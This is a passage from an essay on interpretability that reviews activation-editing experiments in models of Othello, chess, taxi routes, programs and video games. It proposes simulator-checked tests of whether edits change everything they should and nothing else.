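The paper's main text reports the 99.3%, the most lenient of these figures. With about six scenes per intersection, random vectors would succeed at least once for roughly 39% of intersections if they work 8% of the time and the scenes are independent. The 94.0% is therefore better evidence that the edit works for most of the map.

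Beckmann and colleagues score one predicted move, not a route. Since T is next to the destination, the ride would end after that move anyway. They also edit the model over several moves, but not to put the taxi at a different intersection. In one of these tests, they set a direction in the activations that encodes the bearing of the destination, and reset it before every move.

A single move can still be informative, because the right one depends on the edited position and the unedited destination together. In another of the paper's tests, the intersections have an average of 2.3 exits each. A model that moved to T internally but ignored the destination would therefore choose correctly perhaps 40% of the time, well short of 93%. (If T has only one exit, of course, the destination makes no difference.)

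The test doesn't show whether the edited model has the full set of legal moves at T. On average, the edit raises the probability of the correct move from 10.0% to 56.9%, which leaves 43% elsewhere. Some of that may belong on T's other exits, since a model trained on random walks should spread its predictions, but some may still be on moves that are legal only at X. The published scores can't separate the two, but checking the predictions against a street map could.

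Two other experiments in the paper cover more of the map. In one, the researchers feed the average activations for an intersection directly into the model's final classifier and count every move given more than 1% probability as legal. At layer 31, this gives exactly the right set of moves for 99.4% of intersections. The test uses an averaged vector, though, and doesn't run the rest of the network on an edited ride.

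The other experiment is an edit in which the researchers add an intersection's vector to an otherwise neutral prompt, supply a move, and record which intersection's vector grows most at the next position. Across 8,934 streets, the correct neighbour ranks first among all 4,516 candidates 76.6% of the time and in the top five 93.3%. This checks several exits for each starting point, so it comes closer to a full consequence set than teleportation does. But it scores the model's internal position after the move, and a model could represent the right position and still predict badly from it.

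### New meanings for the same program

Programs should suit this kind of test well, since an interpreter can work out everything that follows from a given state. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023), one of the best-known studies in the area, describes its method as an intervention but doesn't edit the model. Jin and Rinard trained a transformer on programs for Karel, a robot on an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles and markers. The language has five operations: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. The model receives five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after, and has to write a program that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. After training, 92.4% of its programs were correct.

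The training data does not include the intermediate grids. Jin and Rinard trained probes to read three facts about these grids from the model's activations as it writes: which way the robot faces, how far it has moved from its start, and whether an obstacle is in front of it. The probes did fairly well, but the activations might contain only a list of the operations so far, and the probes might have learned to execute them.

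To test this, the researchers gave the operations new meanings. For example, a robot that faces north and runs the program "turn right, move" normally ends one square to the east. If "turn right" means "turn left" and vice versa, it ends one square to the west. In a more drastic version, where "turn right" means "move" and "move" means "turn left", it goes one square north and ends up facing west. The researchers ran each of the model's programs again under the new meanings, recorded the new states, and trained a new probe to predict them from the original activations. If the activations held only a list of operations, the new probe should do as well as the original one.

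| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five meanings reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

(The scores are averages of the accuracy on the three facts, in percent.)

Accuracy falls each time, and more so when the new meanings differ more from the real ones. The probe with two hidden layers loses the least accuracy in both cases, probably because it is powerful enough to compute the new state from the real one. Swapping left and right only mirrors the robot's path, as long as no obstacle gets in the way.

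This is evidence that the activations contain information about the real states, beyond a list of operations, but not that the model uses that information. Only the probe's labels change, while the network's activations and output stay the same. The model has no edited state to act on, so there are no new predictions to compare with an interpreter's. The researchers themselves contrast their method with the Othello edits and present it as a way to separate what the model represents from what the probe learns.

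Researchers could feasibly score an activation edit in the same model. They could stop the model halfway through a program, change the robot's facing direction in the activations for all five grids, and let the model write the rest. The interpreter would then run the rest of the program from the edited grids and check whether it reaches the required results. Many endings could be correct, and the interpreter would accept any of them. However, the published probes don't read markers, so an edit made with those probes would leave part of each grid unspecified.

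### Swapping the value of a variable

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, did change activations that carry a variable's value. They trained a 12-layer transformer on programs with 16 assignments and a final query, and it answered more than 99.9% of the queries correctly. A shortened program looks like this:

```
a = 1
b = a
d = 2
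e = d
c = b
f = e
#c:
```

The last line is a query for the value of c. The model has to follow c to b to a, which gives 1, and ignore the other chain.

The researchers ran the model on pairs of programs with different starting numbers. They copied activations from one run into the other along only the 10 directions, out of 512, that best predict the number. The model then gave the new number 92.17% of the time. A similar swap of 26 directions that encode variable names worked 87.08% of the time.

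Suppose such a swap changes the 1 in this program to a 7. An interpreter would return 7 for a, b and c, and 2 for d, e and f. The published score covers only the queried variable, one of the six. An edit that turned every variable into 7 would get the same score as one that changed only a, b and c.

Researchers could easily check the other five by keeping the edited lines and changing only the final letter. The query comes last and the model processes text from left to right, so the activations for the assignments are the same whichever variable the query names.

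Asking for each variable after an edit would also help show whether the model tracks all of their values, which the paper leaves open. Wu and colleagues trained probes to read the values of all 26 possible variables from the activations at the end of each line. At best, the probes got the complete state right 8.9% of the time and the value of an assigned variable right 30.9% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model tracks only the values it needs for the answer. But the model processes the assignments before the query names a variable, so it cannot yet pick out those values. Perhaps each line's own activations hold the value of that line's variable, or a pointer to it, and the model retrieves it at the query. A probe that looks for every variable in one vector would miss a record spread across lines like this, but asking for each variable would find it.

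Some answers might not follow the edit. Early in training, the model learned to guess the number on the first line, and it still uses this shortcut at the end of training. If the answer is on the first line, the early layers often move the number straight to the final position, bypassing the chain of variables. An edit to the chain in a middle layer would come too late to change the answer. The researchers excluded such cases when they looked for the number directions, so a test of all the variables should score first-line values separately.

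### Flipping a hidden sign

The published experiment closest to an edit of execution state is in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* by Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026). They trained 7-billion-parameter language models to work through a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. One of their two systems uses the quaternion units (±1, ±i, ±j and ±k), and each move multiplies the state from the left. The result's letter depends only on which moves have occurred, but its sign also depends on their order, since i · j = k and j · i = −k.

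The researchers flip the state's sign inside the model without changing the text. At layer 12, at the token where the sign appears, they add the difference between the average activations for the two signs, restricted to 16 directions. They then check which sign the model predicts for the next state. For example, if the state is i and the next move is j, the true result is j · i = −k. From the edited state −i, the same move gives j · (−i) = k, so the model should predict a plus sign.

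After the edit, the model's next sign matched the edited state on 80% of test items, and on 91% in a second system with a different multiplication rule. Editing equally large sets of random directions gave about 2%. This is well below 50% because an edit that does nothing leaves the model predicting the old sign, which is always wrong for the edited state. In Mistral-7B, a model from another family, the edit worked in 93% and 94% of cases.

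To check whether the edit simply pushes the model towards "plus", the researchers kept the edited state and changed the move. From −i, the move j gives k but the move k gives −j, so the sign should now be minus. The model produced the sign that fits the actual move more often than the sign that fits the other move, by 57 percentage points in the first system and 68 in the second. Shih and colleagues also copied in activations from a different trace, in which the same state came before a move with the opposite result. The model's output matched the next move in its own trace in 80% of cases and the one in the copied trace in 20%.

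These controls rule out an edit that pushes the model towards a fixed answer, but not one that reverses its next answer without flipping the state, for example by changing how the model processes the move. Multiplying by −1 commutes with every move, so flipping the sign of the state always flips the sign of the next state, and an edit that reversed the answer in another way would pass the same tests. This is less likely because the edit is made at the token that records the current state. A stricter test would need a variable with more than two values, or one that affects several later results in different ways.

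### What an interpreter could check

No published study appears to edit a variable's value inside a code model and then check all the consequences against an interpreter. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) copies activations between inputs to locate state information, but measures only how much the model's preference for one final answer changes. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) replaces intermediate results in a model's written working and finds that later steps and the final answer change to match, but this edits the text the model reads rather than its internal state. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) lists causal studies of code models, including one in which researchers strengthened internal features until the model wrote insecure code. That edit changes the kind of code the model writes, so an interpreter can't provide a single correct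 result to compare it with.

A small program shows what a fuller test could measure:

```
1  x = 3
2  y = x + 1
3  if x > 2:
4      z = y
5  else:
6      z = x
7  w = z + y
```

Suppose researchers edit a model's activations so that x becomes 1 after line 2. A person with a debugger can make the same change in the real program by pausing it after line 2, setting x to 1 and letting it continue. This differs from rewriting line 1, because y has already been calculated from the old x.

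| | Unedited program | x changed to 1 after line 2 | Line 1 rewritten as x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Line that sets z | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| z | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| w | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The model's answer for w would help diagnose the edit. An answer of 5 fits the edited state, and 8 suggests that the edit had no effect. An answer of 3 suggests that the model also recalculated y, as if the program had started with the new value. If the answer is 7, the model may have switched to line 6 but still used the old x there. Checking y, z and the choice of line separately would confirm which of these happened, and the edit should leave y unchanged.

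The swap by Wu and colleagues corresponds to the last column, because the copied activations come from a program that contained a different number from the start. An experimenter has to choose the target column before running the interpreter, or a correct prediction for one column will count as an error for the other.

Some code models already produce the output that such a test needs. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) trains language models on records of running programs to predict the next program state after a debugger command, such as stepping into a function. After an edit, a model like this could report every variable at the next line, and the interpreter could supply the correct values for comparison. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) scores unedited models on how well they predict larger programs' final output and the main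 parts of their state at two fixed points during the run. Those scores could serve as an upper bound for edited runs of the same programs.

As with board moves, changed and unchanged variables need separate scores, because most variables in a long program don't depend on x. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) compares a recurrent network with a simulator, using separate criteria for the intended change and for what should stay the same. An interpreter can separate changed from unchanged variables automatically by running the program from the original and edited states and listing the values that differ.

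## Whether an edit carries over to later steps

The board-game scores so far cover only the first prediction after an edit. Researchers could test whether the model still acts on the edited board at later steps by having a simulator play two or ten more moves from that board, list the legal moves after each one, and compare them with the model's predictions. No published study appears to edit an Othello or chess model once, add further moves and score the later predictions. The available evidence comes from how these networks pass information forward and from a study of models that predict video frames.

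### How an edit could reach the next move

When a transformer receives another move, it starts a new vector that holds only the move and its place in the sequence. It must get everything else about the game by attending to earlier positions, only one of which contains the edit.

Li and colleagues describe Othello-GPT's activations as a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each move. Their edit changes only the last column. If the model computes the board in the next column from the list of moves, it gets the true board and the edit is lost. Some of the edit may survive if the model instead copies part of the board from the edited column.

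Othello-GPT seems to copy some board information from earlier moves. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traces one board feature at the eighth move of a randomly chosen game. The colour of one disc came from the column for move 6, and the colours of three others came from the column for move 7. But the three largest contributions made up only a small part of the feature's strength, which leaves much of its input unexplained.

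This copying takes place in an early layer, where attention can read only the output of the layers before it. An edit that starts at layer 4 would come too late to affect the copying, so the next column would copy the true colours. An edit at every layer has a better chance of being copied.

The 2025 definition of a world model by Li and colleagues helps explain the difficulty. Under that definition, everything the rest of the network uses must pass through the activations z. One move after the edit, z must therefore include every column that the new position reads, so changing only one column may not be enough.

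An edit in a transformer can carry over to the next position. In TaxiGPT, adding an intersection's vector and then supplying a move usually made the correct neighbouring intersection stand out at the next position. But the prompt was otherwise neutral, so no earlier turns pointed to a different location.

A recurrent model works differently, because it updates a state at every token and hands it forward. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, study Mamba language models, in which each layer updates its state like this:

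s(t) = A(t) · s(t−1) + B(t) · x(t)

Here x(t) is the layer's new input, and A(t) controls how much of the old state remains. Suppose researchers add δ to the state at step t. If the layer's later inputs stay the same, the difference after k steps is

A(t+k) · … · A(t+1) · δ

The model can't reread earlier tokens to correct the state, so an edit lasts until the model forgets or overwrites it. Wang and Reid found that earlier content often stays readable in the state, but they made their edits at every position in the prompt, so their results don't show how long a single edit lasts. The edited models also often answered two-step questions with the edited concept itself. For example, a model might answer "Mexico" when asked for the language spoken there.

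### A two-step test in Othello

The position after C5 can show what a longer test would measure. On the true board D5 is black, and on the edited board it is white. White now plays E6, which is legal on both boards and turns E5 white on both. It is black's turn, and the boards still differ only at D5 (x is black, o is white and + is a legal move for black):

```
   True history             Edited history

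     3 4 5 6 7                3 4 5 6 7
 C   . . x . .            C   . . x . .
 D   . x x . .            D   . x o + .
 E   . o o o .            E   . o o o .
 F   + + + + +            F   . + + + .
```

| Black's move | True history | Edited history | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| D6 | illegal | legal | D5 is now a white disc to trap against D4 |
| F3 | legal | illegal | the line through E4 needed a black disc on D5 |
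| F7 | legal | illegal | the line through E6 needed a black disc on D5 |
| F4, F6 | legal | legal | both lines end at D4 |
| F5 | legal | legal | the line now runs through D5 to C5 and traps two discs instead of one |

An ideal unedited model gives each of the five legal moves in the true history a probability of 1/5. Three of these moves are also legal in the edited history, so the null baseline for legal mass is 0.6. The null baseline for top-4 error is 3.2 on average, because the model's top four moves leave out one of the five at random.

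A full test needs four runs on the same transcript:

| Run | Edit after C5 | Edit after E6 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | null baseline |
| 2 | yes | no | shows whether the first edit carries over |
| 3 | no | yes | ordinary one-step edit on the longer game |
| 4 | yes | yes | repeated edit |

Run 2 needs the edited vectors to stay in place while the model processes E6. If the researchers process the longer transcript from the start without the edit, they only repeat run 1. One way to score the result is to compare the old edit with a fresh one:

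retained share = (run 2 − run 1) / (run 3 − run 1)

Suppose the score is legal mass, and run 2 gets 0.7 while run 3 gets 0.98. The old edit then has about a quarter of the effect of a fresh one. A high score in run 4 doesn't show that the first edit lasted, because it might be due only to the second edit. If run 4 scores higher than run 3, the first edit did add something.

Repeating the edit after the next move requires reversing its direction, because Othello-GPT's labels switch with the player to move. A white disc on D5 is "mine" after C5 and "yours" after E6. If the first vector were added again after E6, it would strengthen the record of a black disc instead of making D5 white.

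### Which moves to continue with

The researchers should choose the next move themselves. After C5, a perfectly edited model predicts five moves, three of which (B5, D3 and F5) are legal only on the edited board. If the model chooses its own move, it will therefore pick one that is illegal in the true history 60% of the time.

If white continues with D3, the transcript "C5 D3" breaks the rules, and Othello-GPT was trained only on legal games. The simulator can continue from the edited board but not from the true one, where D3 is illegal, so there is no proper null baseline. If the predictions are poor, the edit may have faded or the illegal move may have disrupted them. Good predictions are ambiguous too, because D3 is legal only if D5 is white, so the move alone could lead the model to treat D5 as white. An unedited run on the same illegal transcript would show how much of the result comes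 from the move.

Even a move that is legal on both boards may test only part of the edit. If white plays C4 instead of E6, black has five legal moves in the true history (B3, C3, D3, E3, F3) and two in the edited one (C3, E3). The edit then only removes legal moves, whereas after E6 it both removes and adds them.

A longer test also has to allow for later moves erasing the difference between the true and edited boards. If black answers E6 with F5, the move turns over E5 in the true history and both E5 and D5 in the edited history, which makes the two boards identical. After that, the edited model should predict the same moves as the unedited one, so matching predictions don't mean the edit failed. In other continuations the difference can spread, because one disc can affect which discs later moves turn over. Researchers therefore need to run the simulator from both boards and score only the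 steps where the legal moves differ.

### How long corrections last in visual world models

The most direct evidence on lasting edits comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, published in September. They studied networks that predict the next image in a game or simulation from earlier images and the player's actions. DIAMOND generates images by diffusion, which turns noise into a picture in several steps. DreamerV3 is recurrent, and STORM uses a transformer. The researchers tested all three on the tile-based game Crafter, the platform game CoinRun and Cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole. Each test goes as follows:

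1. The model receives real images and then predicts four on its own.
2. The researchers edit its activations once while it predicts the fifth.
3. The model predicts eight more images without further edits.
4. The researchers compare each prediction with the real image and score it against an unedited run that has the same actions and random noise.

The gain is the edited run's score minus the unedited run's score, on a scale of 0 to 100. The main edit replaces activations with those the model computes from the real image. This requires knowing the right answer, so it isn't a practical way to correct a model, but it shows whether a good correction at that point in the network can last.

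| Model and task | Gain at the edit | Average gain over the next eight steps | Gain at step eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 8.02 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 12.71 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 1.47 |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| STORM, Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 1.97 |
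| STORM, Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 8.09 |
| STORM, CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 2.65 |

The average gain over the eight later steps is positive in all nine cases. By step eight, six of the gains have shrunk to between 19% and 67% of their size at the edit, and three have grown. For DIAMOND on CoinRun, the confidence interval at step eight includes zero, so the correction may have disappeared.

The paper opens with an example from STORM on CoinRun. The edit lifts the model's accuracy on the terrain to 96.4%, up from 72.2%. After eight more steps, the edited run scores 70.0% and the unedited run 61.3%. Yao and colleagues chose this event because it shows a clear repair that then fades. Its remaining gain of 8.7 points is more than three times the average of 2.65 points for that model and task.

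The researchers also tried ten editors that work without the real image's activations, and these generally did much worse. Three of them beat the main edit's average gain over the later steps for DreamerV3 on Cartpole, but none did for any other model and task. One editor uses the pseudo-inverse of a linear probe, much like some of the Othello edits. It gave a clear lasting gain only for STORM on Crafter, where it averaged 2.06 points.

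Yao and colleagues tested which part of a model's state carries a correction to later steps by letting the edit take effect and then resetting one part to its unedited value. Most of the later effect depended on the newest generated image in DIAMOND and on the recurrent memory in DreamerV3. For one learned edit on Cartpole, resetting the memory removed 4.68 points of a 4.95-point gain, while resetting the code for the current image removed 0.18.

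STORM is the closest of the three to Othello-GPT, and its corrections reached later steps through both the code for the current image and the transformer's stored history. On Cartpole, the main edit's gain over steps 9 to 24 was 5.54 points. Resetting the image code removed 3.10 points, and resetting the stored history removed 2.80. STORM feeds the image code into its next prediction, so the correction becomes part of the next input. In the two-step Othello test, however, the next input is the word for E6, which doesn't indicate the colour of D5. That leaves only the route through earlier positions, so an edit should be harder to sustain in Othello-GPT than in STORM.

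These edits also bring a model closer to what happened, whereas an Othello edit contradicts the moves in the transcript. So the gains don't show how long a counterfactual state would last.

### Training an edit for its later effects

Most editors learn to improve the current prediction, but a lasting edit must also improve later ones. Yao and colleagues used LoReFT, which learns an edit within a few directions of the activations, to test whether training could help edits last. The standard version learned to improve the edited image, while the delayed version learned to improve the next four images with the model's own weights fixed.

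Delayed training gave a better score in three of nine cases at the edit, five of nine over the next eight steps, and six of nine over steps 17 to 24. The clearest improvement was for DIAMOND on Cartpole, where the average gain over eight steps rose from 0.32 to 3.24 points. The gain at the edit was only 0.34, so a test of only the current prediction would have missed nearly all the benefit.

The other results were mixed. Some improvements only made a harmful edit less harmful. For STORM on Crafter, for example, the average went from −1.07 to −0.60. For DIAMOND on CoinRun, delayed training turned an average gain of 0.39 into a loss of 1.17. Training for later effects can help, but so far not reliably.

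### Can researchers reuse an edit at another time?

Instead of relying on one edit to last, researchers could apply it again whenever they need it. Davis and colleagues claim some support for this in chess. They took 200,000 move sequences and grouped those that led to the same arrangement of pieces by different routes, keeping only the larger groups. At each layer they measured how similar the activations within a group were:

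T = (average cosine within groups) − (average cosine between random pairs)

T rose from 0.04 before the first layer to 0.58 at layer 8 and 0.70 at layer 12, and was statistically significant throughout. Davis and colleagues conclude that the model represents a position in much the same way regardless of how the game reached it, and that the same edit should therefore work at different times when the board is the same.

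The first conclusion is plausible, but random pairs are a weak control. Two random positions can differ in how many moves came before, which pieces remain and where they stand. Even two positions that differ by one pawn would be much more alike than a random pair. A better control would compare pairs of identical boards with pairs of nearly identical ones, since most edits change a single piece.

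The test provides less evidence about different points in a game, because move orders that lead to the same chess position usually have the same length. For example, 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 and 1.c4 e6 2.d4 Nf6 reach the same position after four single moves. The paper doesn't separate groups by length, so it's unclear how many of its comparisons involve different points in a game.

Similar activations also don't guarantee that an edit will have the same effect, because the cosine compares whole vectors and the record of one piece may be only a small part of each. Davis and colleagues didn't test this by applying the same edit to several move orders and comparing the predictions.

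For an edit to carry through a game, the direction for a piece on a square would have to keep working as later moves change the rest of the board. Davis and colleagues use a different probe for each stage of a move, and the best edit strength also changes early in the game. In a related example from *MetaOthello*, a fixed rotation of the last layer's activations works well early in the game and less well as the list of moves grows.

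A transformer could rebuild the same record from the moves at every position, so any edit would disappear at the next one. Matching activations for identical boards wouldn't rule this out, even if they matched perfectly. To test reuse, researchers could apply one edit to several move orders of different lengths that reach the same board, and compare each result with the simulator's list.

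## Edits that change some consequences and not others

Even in its first prediction after an edit, the model may reflect only some of the edit's consequences. It may keep predicting a move that the edit made illegal, leave out a move that the edit made legal, or change its prediction for a square that the edit should not affect. An overall error score adds these mistakes together, but researchers who separate them by type can often tell whether the edit wrote the wrong state into the model or the model failed to use the right one.

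### Which board do the predictions fit?

In the position after C5, an edit that turns D5 white should make the model drop C6 from its legal moves, add B5, D3 and F5, and keep C4 and E6. The model can drop C6 just by no longer treating D5 as a disc that white can capture, but to add the other three moves it has to use D5 as an anchor, the white disc at the far end of a capture.

Suppose C6 disappears but the three new moves never appear. It's tempting to conclude that the network handles captures and anchors separately and that the edit reached only one of the two mechanisms. But the simulator would also list exactly C4 and E6 if D5 were empty. The edit may have pushed the record away from "black" without pushing it far enough towards "white", and the model may then have applied the rules correctly to an empty square. So it helps to run the simulator on the other boards that a faulty edit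 could produce:

| State the model might be using | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| D5 black (edit had no effect) | C4, C6, E6 |
| D5 white (edit worked) | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 |
| D5 empty | C4, E6 |
| D5 and D4 both white | B5, B6, E6, F5, F6 |
| D5 white, but black to move | D3 and the rest vanish; D6, E3, F4 |

The fourth row shows spillover, in which an edit to D5 also turns its neighbour D4 white. C4 and D3 become illegal, and B6 and F6 become legal. General damage to the activations might also remove C4 and D3, but it would be unlikely to add exactly B6 and F6.

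Some mixed results don't match any single state of D5. If C6 stays and B5, D3 and F5 all appear, the model is treating D5 as black along one line and as white along three others. Some later layers may still read the old colour from earlier positions in the game, or an early layer may have added C6 to the predictions before the edit and nothing later cancelled it. The result wouldn't prove that the network keeps two records of the square. If the same edit at an earlier layer removed C6, the more likely explanation would be that C6 had been added before the original edit.

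The unchanged moves can help narrow down the explanation. Suppose the model adds B5 and D3 to its predictions and keeps C4 and E6, so that only F5 is missing. F5 needs a black disc on E5 and a white one on D5. The model still predicts E6, which also needs E5 to be black, and it predicts B5 and D3, which both need D5 to be white. It seems to represent both colors correctly but not to combine them along the line from F5. That would suggest separate mechanisms for different directions, although the model would also omit F5 if its internal state wrongly marked that square as occupied.

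New moves may also appear with too little probability. An edit that is too weak could leave the probabilities of C6 and the new moves between their old and new values. Researchers can check this by increasing the edit's strength in small steps. If the probability of C6 falls as those of the new moves rise, the first edit was probably just too weak. If C6 vanishes at low strength and the new moves never become more probable, strength alone doesn't explain the difference.

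The kind of illegal move a model predicts can also help identify its mistake. *From States to Dynamics* sorts illegal Othello moves into those on an occupied square, those that trap nothing, and those that would be legal if it were the opponent's turn. On the edited board, C6 traps nothing, while D6, E3 and F4 are legal only for black. A model that starts predicting those three is probably predicting moves for the wrong player. Predicting F3 would suggest a different mistake, because F3 is legal only for black and only if D5 is still black.

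Some illegal moves have nothing to do with the edit. The same paper finds that even an unedited Othello-GPT puts a small share of its probability on illegal moves. That share grows as the game goes on but stays below about 7%, so a few percent late in a game may be ordinary error.

### Old consequences that persist

A move that survives an edit isn't always a mistake, because a move has to trap discs along only one line. Li and colleagues describe this as an "or" across the eight lines:

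legal(m) = m is empty AND (line 1 traps discs OR line 2 traps discs OR … OR line 8 traps discs)

Suppose white can play D3 because it traps the black disc on D4 against a white disc on D5, and also traps the one on E4 against a white disc on F5. If an edit turns D5 black and D6 is empty, D3 no longer traps anything along the first line. The move is still legal because of the second line, so the edited model should keep predicting it. Someone who checked only the first line would record a failed edit, but the simulator checks all eight directions from D3.

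Moves supported by two lines could also show how a network applies the rule. A model trained on random games should give D3 the same probability whether one line supports it or two. If the probability falls when one line breaks, the network may be adding up support from different lines instead of checking for at least one. Li and colleagues leave open how to recover this "or" rule from edits. A next step would be to break each line separately and then both together.

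Redundancy inside the network can also preserve an old prediction. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* switches off neurons that seem to detect particular board patterns and measures the effect on the probability of a legal move that those patterns support. The probability fell below 1% of its original value in only about 8% of cases, though this was several times the rate in the control condition. The paper concludes that the neurons have the effects it attributes to them, but that other mechanisms must also contribute to the prediction.

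In a model trained on games in which players favour one corner of the board, Baldwin found that a preference from before the edit persisted even when the edit changed the model's top choice. A probe on the middle layers identified a player's favourite corner with 99% accuracy. Much of that accuracy comes from the board itself, because a player's discs collect near the favourite corner, and probes on the model trained on unbiased games reached 93%. Baldwin took the remaining gap as a sign that the biased model might represent the type of player directly, and tried to edit that representation.

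The way Baldwin generated the games gives an exact target for this edit, because players choose their favourite legal move 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. If there are N legal moves and the type of player is clear, the ideal probabilities are

favourite move: 0.8 + 0.2/N  each other legal move: 0.2/N

With eight legal moves, the favourite should get 82.5% and every other move 2.5%. Changing the player's corner from top left to top right should therefore raise the new favourite to 82.5% and lower the old one to 2.5%.

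Baldwin's edit did only the first of these, and only in part. The new favourite became the most likely move, but the old favourite was still more likely than all the remaining legal moves. This would have passed a test that checked only the top choice. When Baldwin edited only one layer, the predictions went back to normal. No edit strength fully reversed a preference from one corner to the opposite one, and when Baldwin increased the strength further, the model gave all moves similar probabilities, whether or not they were legal.

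The old preference may have remained because the edit changed only one source of information about the player. The list of moves and the discs already on the board still pointed to the top left corner. That would explain the need to edit several layers, but the experiment doesn't show which source maintained the preference.

### New consequences that stay missing

Nanda and colleagues tried to change a disc's colour indirectly. Othello-GPT represents which discs the latest move flipped, as well as the contents of each square, and a linear probe detects the flipped discs with an F1 score of up to 97%. They chose one flipped disc at random and subtracted the probe's "flipped" direction from the activations. The model should then predict the legal moves for a board on which that disc was not flipped.

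In the position after C5, for example, D5 has just turned from white to black, so subtracting "D5 was flipped" has the same target as editing D5 to white. Either edit should make the model stop predicting C6 and start predicting B5, D3 and F5.

The average error fell by 71%, from 1.686 to 0.486. Direct edits to a disc's colour reduced it by 96%. At most 24% of the "flipped" cases therefore contain a wrong move, compared with at most 5% for direct edits. The averages don't show which moves are wrong, so the remaining errors could be old moves that persist, new ones that never appear, or both.

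One possible explanation is that the network uses "flipped" as one of several clues to the current colours, so removing it could leave the others in place. A program could track the board by turning over the flipped discs after each move. Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer can't do this for a whole game, because it would need about as many layers as there are moves. Othello-GPT has eight layers for up to 60 moves, so it must work out much of the board in some other way.

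The part of the edit that worked could also have a less interesting explanation. A disc that the opponent has just flipped always belongs to the opponent, so "flipped" implies "yours" for the player to move. A probe trained to find flipped discs may therefore rely partly on the direction for "yours". Subtracting the probe's vector would then change the recorded colour directly, though less accurately than an edit designed for that purpose. Researchers could check this by applying the ordinary colour probe to D5 after the subtraction. If the probe still classifies the disc as "yours" but the model's predictions change, the "flipped" record has an effect of its own.

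Wang and Reid's edits to language models also often changed a concept without producing the answer that should follow from it. For example, after an edit replaces Einstein with Newton, a model asked for the scientist's first name should answer "Isaac". With the stronger type of edit, each of the five models answered with the new concept itself, such as "Newton", in 37 to 74 of 90 trials, and gave the right answer in at most six.

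In one of these models, Mamba-3, editing only the recurrent state gave 16 right answers. Editing the residual stream as well gave none, and in 11 of those 16 trials the model named the concept instead. Wang and Reid caution that these outputs don't identify the mechanism. The edit could make the new word so likely that the model outputs it instead of the answer, or it could disrupt the step that maps a person to a first name.

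### Changes that the edit should not cause

Baldwin also gives an example of spillover in Othello. In one position, changing the corner disc A1 from white to black should have no effect on the legal moves, but after the edit the model gave the legal move B4 a low probability. The board probe showed that B2, the square diagonally next to A1, had also turned black. B4 is illegal on the board that the probe read after the edit, so the low probability was consistent with that board but not with the intended one.

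An edit that changes no legal moves is one of the best tests available for spillover, because any change in the model's predictions is an error. However, such an edit is useless for testing whether edits work.

The vectors for A1 and B2 explain how the spillover happens. If an edit adds a vector of length α in the direction of w(A1), the probe's score for the matching content of B2 changes by

α · ‖w(B2)‖ · cos θ

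where θ is the angle between the two directions. If they are at right angles, cos θ is zero and B2 keeps its score. Baldwin found that neighbouring squares tend to have more similar directions than distant ones, so a strong enough push on one square can also flip the next. A weaker push might have changed A1 alone. Baldwin thinks better tuning could fix this example, but that adding separate vectors would not work for changing ten or more discs at once.

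The overlap could come from the model, which may represent neighbouring squares in such similar directions that nothing can change A1 without disturbing B2. Or the model may keep the squares apart, and the probe may have mixed them because it learned that B2's colour helps predict A1's. Baldwin leaves this open. One could test this by removing the part of the A1 vector that points along B2's direction, then repeating the edit in a position where A1 affects the legal moves. If the right moves changed and B2 stayed the same, the probe would be the more likely cause.

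Li and colleagues tried to prevent spillover by penalizing changes to the other 63 squares. Without the penalty, edits starting at layer 5 left an average of 0.22 errors per case. Of the nine penalty weights they tried, only 0.3 did better, with 0.19 errors. The neighbouring weight of 0.2 did worst, with 0.77, so the small improvement could easily be chance. Their edits may still have caused spillover, because the score counts wrong moves rather than wrong squares, and many squares can change without affecting the next move. The penalty could also have prevented some spillover while weakening the intended change.

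### Changing whose turn it is

Some edits are supposed to change many squares of the record at once. Baldwin trained a probe to read whose turn it is, with more than 99% accuracy. Counting the moves usually gives the same answer, but not always, because a player without a legal move has to pass. Baldwin then added the direction for "black to play" in positions where white was to move, and vice versa.

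An edit that changes whose turn it is should leave the discs where they are but switch every disc's label, because the model labels each one as "mine" or "yours". In the position after C5, giving the move to black would change the legal moves from C4, C6 and E6 to E3, F3 and F4.

In Baldwin's main example, an edit after the first layer gave nearly the right set of moves, along with two illegal ones that were just as likely. The board record changed only over the next few layers, which built a new board with most labels reversed but some squares wrong. Baldwin suggests that the changed turn interferes with how the network works out the discs step by step. Researchers could check whether these errors caused the two illegal moves by giving the rebuilt board to a simulator and seeing whether both moves are legal there.

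Over many positions, edits after the first layer worked best, and edits at later layers needed a stronger push. This makes sense if the turn affects predictions mainly through how the model builds the board, since a late edit has to change a board that is already built. Edits in the first few moves of a game were much less successful than edits later in the game, possibly because the model has memorised common openings. Nanda and colleagues suggest memorisation to explain why, in these early moves, Othello-GPT sometimes has both the board and the legal moves correct by the end of its first layer, in which case an edit after that layer would come too late.

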